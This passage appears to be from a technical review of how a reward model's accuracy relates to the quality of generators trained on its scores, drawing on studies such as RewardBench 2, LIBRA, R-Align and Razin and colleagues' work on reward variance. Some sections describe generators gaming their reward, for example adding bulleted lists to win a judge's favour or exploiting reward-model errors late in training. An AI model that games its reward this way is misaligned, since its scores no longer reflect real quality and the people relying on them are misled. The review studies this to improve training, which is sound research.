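Ties count as errors, so the accuracies below 50% are not worse than chance. The comparison between the second and third rows best supports the theorem. The great pair improved accuracy more on the stronger model's answers and less on the untrained generator's, and it led to better training. But the last row does not fit the theorem, since accuracy on the stronger model's answers fell slightly while the win rate rose by 3 points.

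GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, which could inflate the win rates. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria curated by experts, were also higher for the great pair than for the good one (0.316 versus 0.291).

Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model worked less well when trained on excellent answers than when trained on the generator's own. The generator's win rate was 22.4% when the training pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.8% when they came from the generator itself. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's answers.

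The scorer's accuracy on the untrained generator's answers may matter more for training on selected samples than it did in this experiment. In a single round of selection, the scorer ranks only those answers, whereas in an online run it soon ranks answers from an improved generator.

### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

The toy scorers show that scorers with similar accuracy can lead to different results, but not how often this happens with real reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues measured this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), using ten reward models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained all ten on the same preference data, but swapped the preferred and dispreferred answers in a different share of pairs for each. They then treated each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect scorers, which gave 90 combinations.

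They optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against every reward model in two ways. One was best-of-1280 selection with no training afterwards. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online reinforcement-learning method, with no KL penalty. Let J be the average gold score, π₀ the starting generator, π the result of optimising against the imperfect scorer, and π* the result of optimising against the gold one. The outcome measure was the normalised drop ratio:

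(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

A higher ratio is better, despite its name. It is 1 when the imperfect scorer works as well as the gold one, 0 when optimisation doesn't improve the generator, and negative when optimisation makes it worse. The researchers use the ratio to estimate regret, the quality lost by optimising against the wrong scorer.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs, predicted this outcome moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Scorers with similar accuracy still led to quite different outcomes. The PPO figure also seems imprecise, since in a follow-up with the same reward models it was 0.48 without a KL penalty and 0.67 with a moderate one. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent results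 would.

Wen and colleagues then varied the test set to see what made accuracy more predictive. They ranked several answers to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different ranks. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of a high-ranked and a middle-ranked answer, as the *Chasing the Tail* theorem would suggest. Pairs of a middle-ranked and a low-ranked answer worked best for best-of-N.

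The best-of-N result is surprising, since the best of 1,280 samples comes from the extreme top of the ranking. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-N optimises less aggressively than PPO. Another possibility is that swapped labels weaken a reward model at every rank. Middling and low-ranked pairs could then be the best gauge of how noisy a scorer is, even if its errors at the top are the harmful ones.

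Testing on more answers per prompt also helped slightly. With five answers instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts. The researchers also simulated labelling effort by counting the noisy pairwise comparisons a sorting program needed to rank the answers. For a fixed number of comparisons, extra answers per prompt helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant advantage for PPO.

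The choice of prompts mattered more in some areas. For best-of-N on maths prompts, accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while the correlation for accuracy on any other category was at most 0.34. This pattern did not appear with PPO.

Using test pairs from the generator itself did not consistently help. Compared with the original RewardBench pairs, they lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. This appears to conflict with the caption experiment, in which training on the generator's own errors improved selection but lowered benchmark accuracy. The results may differ because the scorers varied in different ways. Swapping labels at random makes a reward model worse at everything, so almost any test can detect it. The caption scorers, however, had learned from different kinds of comparison and were good at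 different things. In line with this, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

Wen and colleagues also compared their results with the normal-noise model. In that model, if the noise varies as much as true quality does, accuracy is 75% and half of any rise in the score reflects a real improvement in quality. Some combinations of scorer and gold standard fell far from the predicted curve. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold score hardly dropped as N grew. With another, it declined for nearly every scorer, including some with similar accuracy. Normally distributed noise that is independent of quality cannot produce such a decline, and Wen and colleagues suspect that more complex kinds of error caused it.

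In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared measures of accuracy by training generators. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine public reward models scored every answer. For each reward model, the researchers then trained the generator with DPO, using the highest-scored answer as the preferred sample and one of random rank as the dispreferred one. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models, whose ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the generator before DPO.

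The best predictor of these ratings was a reward model's pairwise accuracy on human votes between answers from 20 other models. Its accuracy at telling a single model's correct answers from its incorrect ones predicted them less well. Agreement between its ranking of the 20 models and the human ranking predicted almost nothing, probably because averaging over many prompts hides errors on individual pairs. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did.

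Human votes decided the outcome, so the measure that also used human votes had an advantage. Nine reward models are also too few to rank the measures reliably. The reported correlation between the researchers' evaluations and the final ratings is 0.77, but with nine data points the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

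## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better generator

Frick and colleagues had only nine reward models, too few to determine how closely a trained generator's quality follows its reward model's accuracy. Several other groups have trained generators with reward models of differing accuracy, and their results conflict, partly because their training methods differ. More accurate reward models have mostly given better results when used to choose from a fixed pool of samples, while the clearest exceptions come from online reinforcement learning.

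### Labelling samples for DPO

In *LIBRA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) made the comparison closest to the selection loop. They took two small reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and sampled four solutions to each maths problem in a training set. A scorer marked each solution correct or incorrect without seeing the reference answer. They then paired solutions marked correct with solutions to the same problem marked incorrect, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. They did this with seven scorers and tested the trained generators on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a US maths competition with 30 problems a year.

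To measure the scorers' accuracy, they collected 3,740 solutions to 204 hard problems from five reasoning models. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The seven scorers included these five:

| Scorer | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 55.1% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | Judge that writes its verdict | 57.7% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | Reward model for maths | 66.6% |
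| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning model used as a judge | 73.7% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | Reasoning model trained to judge | 81.7% |

Both generators tended to do better on the exams when the scorer was more accurate. Scorers that did not reason at length before their verdict helped little. The most accurate scorer, Libra-RM-32B-MATH, raised the Qwen generator from 55.5% to 57.7% on the 2024 exam and from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 exam. It raised the Llama generator from 30.7% to 35.4% on the 2025 exam. A gain of four percentage points is a little more than one extra problem out of 30.

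A single accuracy figure hides two error rates. Libra-RM-32B-MATH and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B accepted almost the same share of correct solutions, 89% and 90%. They differed on wrong solutions, of which Libra-RM accepted 25% and R1-Distill 43%. To see what this does to the training data, take a problem that the generator solves half the time, and suppose that a scorer's errors on different solutions are independent. The pairs then divide like this:

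| Scorer | Correct preferred to wrong | Wrong preferred to correct | Both correct or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% accurate on correct and wrong solutions alike | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | 68% | 3% | 29% |

The weakest scorer reverses two pairs for every three it orders correctly. The two stronger scorers rarely reverse pairs, and the better of the two differs mainly in producing fewer pairs that carry no information about correctness.

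The experiment's design favoured its own measure of accuracy. The 204 benchmark problems included the same two AIME exams that the researchers used to test the generators, and one of the two generators, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote a fifth of the solutions. Few developers can test a reward model under conditions so close to its actual use. A more general benchmark would have ranked the two reward models in the opposite order. On the reasoning pairs in the original RewardBench, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 98.1% and Libra-RM-32B-MATH scores 95.1%.

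Ordinary reward models were also at a disadvantage because Zhou and colleagues turned the models' scores into verdicts using the same cut-off for every problem, although training on comparisons does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Ranking the four solutions to each problem would have avoided this, but it probably would not have closed the gap. On a harder set of pairs from the MATH dataset, where only the order of the two scores matters, Skywork-Reward's accuracy is 63.0% and Libra-RM's is 92.8%.

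Other DPO experiments with a fixed pool of samples had mixed results. Qi and colleagues trained a better generator with exact labels than with self-generated labels, but in Li and colleagues' caption experiment, training on verified pairs worked no better than training on random ones.

### Best-of-16 and PPO with the same reward models

*RewardBench 2* covers far more reward models, but its experiments did not include training a generator on selected samples. On most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. To see whether this score predicts how well a reward model selects samples, the researchers had Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same open model that Pan and colleagues started from, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. A reward model's benchmark score had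 a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of its picks.

Stronger generators already got more of their 16 answers right in this experiment, so the choice of reward model made less difference.

A second experiment used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
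|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the generator's own lineage | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same lineage, trained on different prompts from those in PPO | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, an extra 19 points on the benchmark made no difference to PPO results. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The correlation with benchmark score is 0.72 for best-of-16 and −0.26 for PPO, and the 0.72 drops to 0.35 without the weakest of the nine. The benchmark may therefore be much better at separating poor reward models from decent ones than at ranking the decent ones.

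Extra accuracy could still be useful despite the plateau. The same generator scored 60.3 after DPO on preference data that was also used to train these reward models, so about 60 may be the highest score possible with this generator, these prompts and these tests. The score reported for each reward model also comes from the best intermediate checkpoint over a range of settings, which would hide any decline later in training.

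### Reward models from another lineage

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers out of 16, yet PPO with them barely improved the generator. A reward model built on Tulu scored 67.9 on the benchmark, and the generator trained with it scored 60.4. Two reward models built on Llama with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes scored 72.9 and 71.9, but the generators trained with them scored only 54.5 and 55.8. A weaker KL penalty did not remove the gap. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct derive from the same base model, so they differ only in their later training.

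Another experiment in *RewardBench 2* suggests a possible cause of the drop. The researchers collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models rank them. Each reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model, or from closely related models, higher than other reward models did. During PPO, a generator could raise its reward by shifting towards the style its reward model favours. This bias would affect best-of-16 less, because the same generator wrote all the candidates. The researchers did not test whether the bias causes the drop.

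If this explanation is right, lineage should matter less in a single round of selection. Zhou and colleagues' result fits that prediction. Libra-RM-32B-MATH derives from a Qwen model, but its labels helped the Llama generator slightly more than the Qwen one on the 2025 exam.

A mismatch between reward model and generator does not always hurt PPO either. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained four generators with PPO against seven reward models and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-8B, which derives from Llama 3.1, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 1.9 points and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 2.1. Two InternLM reward models helped an InternLM generator more than the others, but by small margins. The large penalty in *RewardBench 2* may be specific to its set-up.

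### Do larger reward models teach better?

The experiment by Dou and colleagues includes three families of reward model in two sizes each, so it also allows a comparison by size. The table gives each reward model's gain, averaged across the four generators.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward | 7 billion | 0.5 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 20 billion | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Reward | 8 billion | 1.7 |
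| Skywork-Reward | 27 billion | 2.2 |
| WorldPM | 72 billion | 3.2 |
| POLAR | 1.8 billion | 5.2 |
| POLAR | 7 billion | 6.9 |

Within each family, the larger reward model trained better generators on average, but the differences between families were bigger. The smallest reward model in the table did better than the largest with all four generators.

POLAR, the researchers' own method, first trains a reward model on a large synthetic dataset to recognise whether the same language model wrote two answers, then fine-tunes it on human rankings. During PPO, POLAR compares each sample with a reference answer that the other reward models do not get. To test how much the reference answer and the first training stage help, Dou and colleagues removed them for one generator, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which started at 56.5.

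| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with no reference answer | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With a reference answer | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With a reference answer and the first training stage | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The top row best isolates the effect of reward model size, because both reward models learned from the same human rankings in the same way. The larger one added 2.1 points in that row, but only 0.6 with the full method. The reference answer accounts for one to two points of POLAR's lead, and the first training stage for two to three.

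Accuracy would not have predicted these differences. The two POLAR models had similar accuracy on pairs of answers, for example 79.7% and 81.0% on science and maths questions, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 3.6 points higher when trained with the larger one. Reward models without the first training stage were also competitive on accuracy, though they trained worse generators. This may be partly because the accuracy test was narrow. It gave the reward model the best answer to a question as a reference and measured only whether the model preferred the second-best answer to the third-best.

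### Equal accuracy, different generators

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

Each judge then provided the reward for PPO training of Qwen3-8B. The judge compared every new answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the generator received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 otherwise. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the generator's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B as the judge, the reward rose steadily but the benchmark average collapsed.

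Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons. In their example, someone describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but it does so because the answer uses a bulleted list. To measure how often this happens, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' reasoning with a reference explanation for each pair. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the reasoning did not match the reference in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

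Training uses only the judge's reward, not its reasoning, so bad reasoning can harm the generator only by making later verdicts wrong. A judge that rewards bulleted lists will be right as long as better answers happen to have more of them, but the generator can learn to add lists without improving anything else.

To test this more widely, the researchers counted a verdict as correct only if its reasoning also matched the reference. Across the seven judges they used for PPO, this stricter score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained generator's average, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. Much of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B, for which ordinary accuracy was a very poor guide. In the published results for the other six, the correlation is 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy, so ordinary accuracy also predicted the generator's average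 fairly well.

*R-Align* provides a better-controlled comparison of two judges, both trained from Qwen3-8B. Lai and colleagues rewarded one for every correct verdict and the other only when its reasoning matched as well. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks, but the generator averaged 57.6 after PPO with the first judge and 59.7 with the second. Training on verdicts alone raised the first judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2% but did not improve the generator, which had averaged 58.1 with the untrained judge.

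### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, went further and concluded that moderately accurate reward models train better generators than highly accurate ones. Their generators were three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller kind of language model, trained to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, they trained these reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps, which gave accuracies between 44% and 77%. They then ran PPO and stopped a run if the generator moved too far from its starting point. For all three qualities, a moderately accurate reward model trained the best generator.

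The evidence for a paradox is weak. Other reward models graded the trained generators, and their accuracies were 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, less than one percentage point above the most accurate reward models used in training. Any errors the graders shared with the training models should, if anything, have favoured the generators trained with the most accurate reward models, so shared errors do not explain the result. But the graders were wrong too often to establish which generator was better.

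The conclusion also depends on which reward model gave the single best result, and many models are moderately accurate while only one can be the most accurate. If ten reward models were equally useful, the best result would come from a model other than the most accurate one 90% of the time by chance alone.

Chen and colleagues suggest that moderate accuracy prevents overfitting and provides more suitable rewards, but the pattern of rewards differs by task. With T5-small, the rewards from the reward model that worked best, compared with those from the most accurate one, were higher and more variable for relevance, higher and less variable for factuality, and lower and more variable for completeness. An explanation broad enough to fit all three patterns would be hard to disprove. The researchers note that they tested only one dataset, one family of generators and one reward model architecture.

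### Why the results disagree

In most experiments where the scorer chose from a fixed pool, for DPO or for best-of-16, more accurate scorers gave better results. The plateau, the collapse and the supposed paradox all come from experiments with PPO. Even for PPO, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the outcome moderately well. But the answers being scored keep changing during PPO. Researchers measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, and late in a PPO run the generator may write answers unlike any in that set. In one round of selection, the scorer is applied only to answers from the starting generator.

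The range of accuracies compared also matters. The scorers that Zhou and colleagues compared ranged from near chance to 82% accuracy, while the two main judges in *R-Align* were almost equally accurate. With a gap that small, any other difference between two scorers can determine which one trains the better generator. Qwen3-14B, for example, belongs to the same model family as the generator it trained, which may have helped. In *RewardBench 2*, accuracy had a large effect when very poor reward models were included and none among the nine decent ones.

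Some experiments also measured the reward model's accuracy by one standard and the generator's improvement by another. Zhou and colleagues measured both by whether the final answer was correct. In *R-Align*, however, two of the three accuracy benchmarks used human preferences, while five of the eight tests of the generator covered maths, science, coding and precise instructions. A judge that predicts which answers people prefer can still make a generator worse at maths. Training with Qwen3-14B as the judge raised the generator's score on a chat benchmark from 26.5 to 51.0 but lowered its score on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, from 67.6 to 64.1.

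These comparisons between scorers all varied something besides accuracy. The best scorers in *LIBRA* were also the best at reasoning through maths problems, POLAR had reference answers, and the more accurate reward models in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* had generally trained for longer. Adding errors at known rates to an exact verifier isolates the effect of accuracy more cleanly.

### A field where experts disagree

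Accuracy is harder to define when there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with the resulting labels 77% of the time.

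The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst agreed on about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so almost all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

The selection loop depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, where the result looks worse. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. A generator trained on those choices would mostly learn from the proposals the experts rated lower.

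The instructions may partly explain this. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, which was not supposed to be the focus under the researchers' rubric. Hiding the prompt improved the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points.

Human labels would not be an easy substitute. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions, so a reward model trained on their first impressions would have had little to learn from. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. One commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and had the same doubt about the models, which used few tokens and had no web search.

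Baig and colleagues propose *TASTE* as a test for methods that aim to improve models' research judgement, but they did not train a generator on samples chosen by a scorer. They did use selection to produce the proposals, through several stages of best-of-N with Opus 4.6 as a grader. Those stages may have removed the differences in quality that models notice most easily. If so, models might sort a generator's raw samples better than they sorted the remaining proposals.

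## How far apart the scores lie

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers. Online reinforcement learning also uses the distances between the scores, because each answer's update depends on how far its score lies from the average. This could explain some of the cases where a more accurate reward model did not train a better generator with PPO. The distances should matter less for training on selected samples, because most selection rules use only the order.

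### The same ranking with a different spread

Reward variance measures how far apart a scorer's ratings of one generator's answers to a prompt lie. With r̄ for the average score and π(y) for the probability that the generator writes answer y,

variance = Σ π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)²

This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples.

In the pen example, the reward model, here called the wide scorer, gives four scores that average 0.9 when the generator writes each answer a quarter of the time. An invented narrow scorer has the same average and ranking, but the gaps between its scores are a tenth as large. Each answer starts with a probability of 25%, and the last two columns show its probability after one step of online training.

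| Answer | Wide scorer | Narrow scorer | After one step, wide | After one step, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2.1 | 1.02 | 32.7% | 25.8% |
| C (wrong) | 1.3 | 0.94 | 26.8% | 25.2% |
| B (correct) | 0.9 | 0.90 | 24.2% | 25.0% |
| D (wrong) | −0.7 | 0.74 | 16.2% | 24.0% |
| Variance | 1.04 | 0.0104 | | |

The step is a plain policy gradient in which every answer has its own logit. It changes the logit of answer y by π(y)(r(y) − r̄). For A, this change is 0.30 with the wide scorer and 0.03 with the narrow one, even though both scorers have a pairwise accuracy of 75%.

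Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so the score variances of different reward models can be compared only after their scores are on a common scale.

### Why small gaps slow online training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out what low variance does to policy gradient methods such as PPO. When every answer has its own logit and there is no KL penalty, the squared length of the gradient is

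Σ π(y)² · (r(y) − r̄)²

Since π(y) is at most 1, this cannot exceed the variance. When the variance is low, the objective is almost flat, so no small change to the generator raises the average score much. A related limit holds for real language models.

A small gradient would do little harm if it grew quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues proved that it cannot, because low variance also shrinks the higher derivatives, which control how fast the gradient changes. The result is a minimum for the training time t needed to raise the average reward by a given amount:

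t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

Here V is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the maximum answer length, the strength of the KL penalty and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The same minimum time applies to improving true quality, since a generator that hardly changes cannot improve by any measure. The formula gives only a lower limit, so high variance does not guarantee fast training.

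Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a scorer that ranks every answer correctly, because the scores can be arbitrarily close together. Razin and colleagues contrast this with a scorer that gives one good answer y a high score and ranks almost every other pair wrongly. Online training with that scorer can be fast, taking time at most proportional to 1/π(y). They prove more generally that at almost any level of accuracy, some scorers train the generator quickly and others slowly, and they do not conclude that accuracy is harmful.

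These proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real methods estimate the gradient from a few samples. The V^(−1/3) limit applies to ordinary language models, but the comparison between accurate and inaccurate scorers applies only to "tabular" generators, which have a separate logit for each complete answer and so cannot use what they learn from one answer on similar ones.

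Shrinking all the scores by the same factor need not be a real handicap, though the theorems also treat it as one. In the idealised setting without a KL penalty, multiplying all scores by 10 makes training run ten times as fast. GRPO in its usual form divides each group's scores by their spread, so the wide and narrow scorers would produce identical updates. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up the scores also amplifies the noise in estimated gradients, and doing so did not change their results in preliminary experiments.

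Higher initial variance does not always mean faster training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) constructs a case in which the true reward has a higher initial variance than an imperfect one but trains the generator more slowly. The true reward gives partial credit to a mediocre answer, so the generator settles on that answer. The variance then collapses, and progress towards the best answer stalls. The imperfect reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score, so the generator moves directly to the best one.

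### The best scorer depends on the generator

The variance of the scores depends on both the scorer and the generator. Suppose a maths problem has two good solutions, one by algebra and one by a diagram. One scorer gives 1 to the algebraic solution and 0 to everything else, and a second scorer does the same for the diagram. If a generator writes the algebraic solution 30% of the time and the diagram once in 10,000 tries, the variance is 0.21 for the algebra scorer and 0.0001 for the diagram scorer. For a generator with those two rates swapped, the variances swap too.

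Razin and colleagues used the same construction to prove that neither reward model is better for every generator, even when the generators start with equal average quality. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score cannot reflect this.

They also tested four public reward models on generators from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, and which one raised true quality the most depended on the generator. For every generator, the scores given by RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench result of the four (65.4), had the highest variance. Training raised those scores more than it raised the other models' scores, but RM-Gemma-2B was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. The most accurate reward model did not always raise true quality the most either.

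### Testing variance against accuracy

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, an online method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true quality of the answers. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the generator rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth scorer by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

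| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy, generator's own answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores, −0.28 with its accuracy on the generator's own answers and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM directly.

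The advantage did not last. With longer training against an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall, because the generator learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Generators trained against more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true quality with less KL divergence.

The correlations come from six scorers, and the squeezed one strongly influences them. Among the other five, ranking by variance gives the same order as ranking by accuracy on the generator's own answers, so comparing them cannot establish which of the two matters. The published rank correlations fit only one ordering of the gains, from largest to smallest: 50%, 75%, 100%, 25%, squeezed ArmoRM, 0%. The scorer with the highest variance (100%) came third, and the squeezed scorer still beat the one that had never seen the generator's own answers (0%).

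A further experiment with Pythia-1B makes the role of variance less clear. Razin and colleagues rescaled each reward model so that its average variance at the start was 1. This removed any advantage under the V^(−1/3) limit, yet the variance measured before rescaling still predicted which reward model trained the generator faster. They take this as a sign that the relationship is robust, but it could also mean that variance is partly a proxy for something else, such as how well a reward model works on the generator's own answers.

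### What carries over to training on selected samples

A selection rule that uses only the order of the scores gives the same result with the wide and narrow scorers, but other rules give different results. The table shows the results of applying five rules to one batch that contains all four pen answers.

| Selection rule | Wide scorer | Narrow scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest score | A | A |
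| Pair the highest with the lowest | A over D | A over D |
| Keep every score above 1.0 | A and C | A |
| Pair them only if the gap exceeds 0.5 | A over D | no pair |
| Round to whole numbers, keep the highest | A | four-way tie |

Noise has a similar effect to rounding. A judge that writes out its reasoning may give the same answer a slightly different score each time. If this adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every score, the wide scorer still ranks A above C 99.8% of the time, but the narrow one does so only 61% of the time. Small gaps then lower the measured accuracy, provided the accuracy test includes the same noise.

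Razin and colleagues' own proposition shows that the paradox does not arise for best-of-N when there are no ties or noise. For any generator and any N, no scorer selects better answers on average than a perfectly accurate one, because a perfectly accurate scorer picks the best sample in every batch. This holds however close together the scores are.

The proposition covers the quality of the selected answers, not the quality of a generator trained on them. Razin and colleagues leave rejection sampling and methods like DPO as open questions. We can reasonably infer that a perfectly accurate scorer with tiny gaps between scores also suits imitation, because the imitation loss doesn't depend on the scores and the training set has the highest average quality that selection can achieve.

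The inference is weaker for DPO because the choice of dispreferred answer can depend on the distances between scores. Xiao and colleagues usually got the best results with the answer that scored about two standard deviations below the mean. Shrinking all the distances by the same factor would not change which answer that is, but compressing only part of the scorer's range might.

Selection also behaves differently when the best answer is rare. Suppose the generator writes it 0.1% of the time, a perfectly accurate scorer picks the best of eight samples, and the generator copies the selected distribution exactly. The best answer's probability rises to 0.8% after one round, then to 6.2%, 40% and 98% over the next three, regardless of the gaps between the scores. A mediocre answer that earns partial credit does not slow the rise. These figures are averages over many batches. In the first round,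 a single batch of eight lacks the best answer more than 99% of the time, and imitation then makes other answers more likely.

The dependence on the generator also applies here, but because of coverage rather than a flat objective. With the generator that favours algebra, the diagram scorer scores all 16 samples 0 in 99.8% of batches, so the scores give no basis for selecting one over another. Selection would still work if the diagram scorer also ranked the other answers correctly, even by tiny margins.

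### When most answers get the same score

Ties are common with a verifier, because the samples for an easy prompt may all pass and those for a hard prompt may all fail. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that pass. This is close to zero when nearly all or nearly none of the answers pass.

*ReDit* (2025) argues that such pass-or-fail rewards have too little variance, proposes adding random noise to them during online training, and reports faster and better training. But at p = 0.5 a pass-or-fail reward has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible on a scale from 0 to 1, so pass-or-fail scoring does not in itself make the variance low. Noise would not help selection, because breaking ties at random adds no information about the quality of the tied answers.

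Language models that score answers on a scale also produce many ties, often at the top. Suppose a judge gives its highest score to a fraction s of the generator's answers, and these are in fact the best ones. Best-of-N then picks at random among those it samples. The selected answer's average percentile among the generator's answers is at most 100 − 50s, however large N is, compared with 50 for a random pick.

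Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded an extreme case in *Correct Is Not Enough*, where nearly all the samples got the same rating. They used GRPO to train a planner, a model that writes out the reasoning for a programming task, while a second, frozen model turned the reasoning into a program. Half the reward came from unit tests, and the other half was a rating of the reasoning multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the frozen model's success rate. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated the reasoning using a written rubric, it gave 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5%) the top mark.

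The system averaged 51.5% on four coding benchmarks with this judge, 52.3% with unit tests alone, and 54.9% with ratings from a reward model trained to separate sound reasoning from flawed versions of it. The judge therefore gave no measurable improvement over unit tests alone, even though it used the same written rubric that the researchers had used to label the reward model's training data.

The same judge would be almost useless for selecting samples. By the formula above, its best-of-N picks would average at most the 52nd percentile. If the judge gave top marks independently across samples, all eight samples would tie on 69% of prompts, and those prompts would yield no preference pair.

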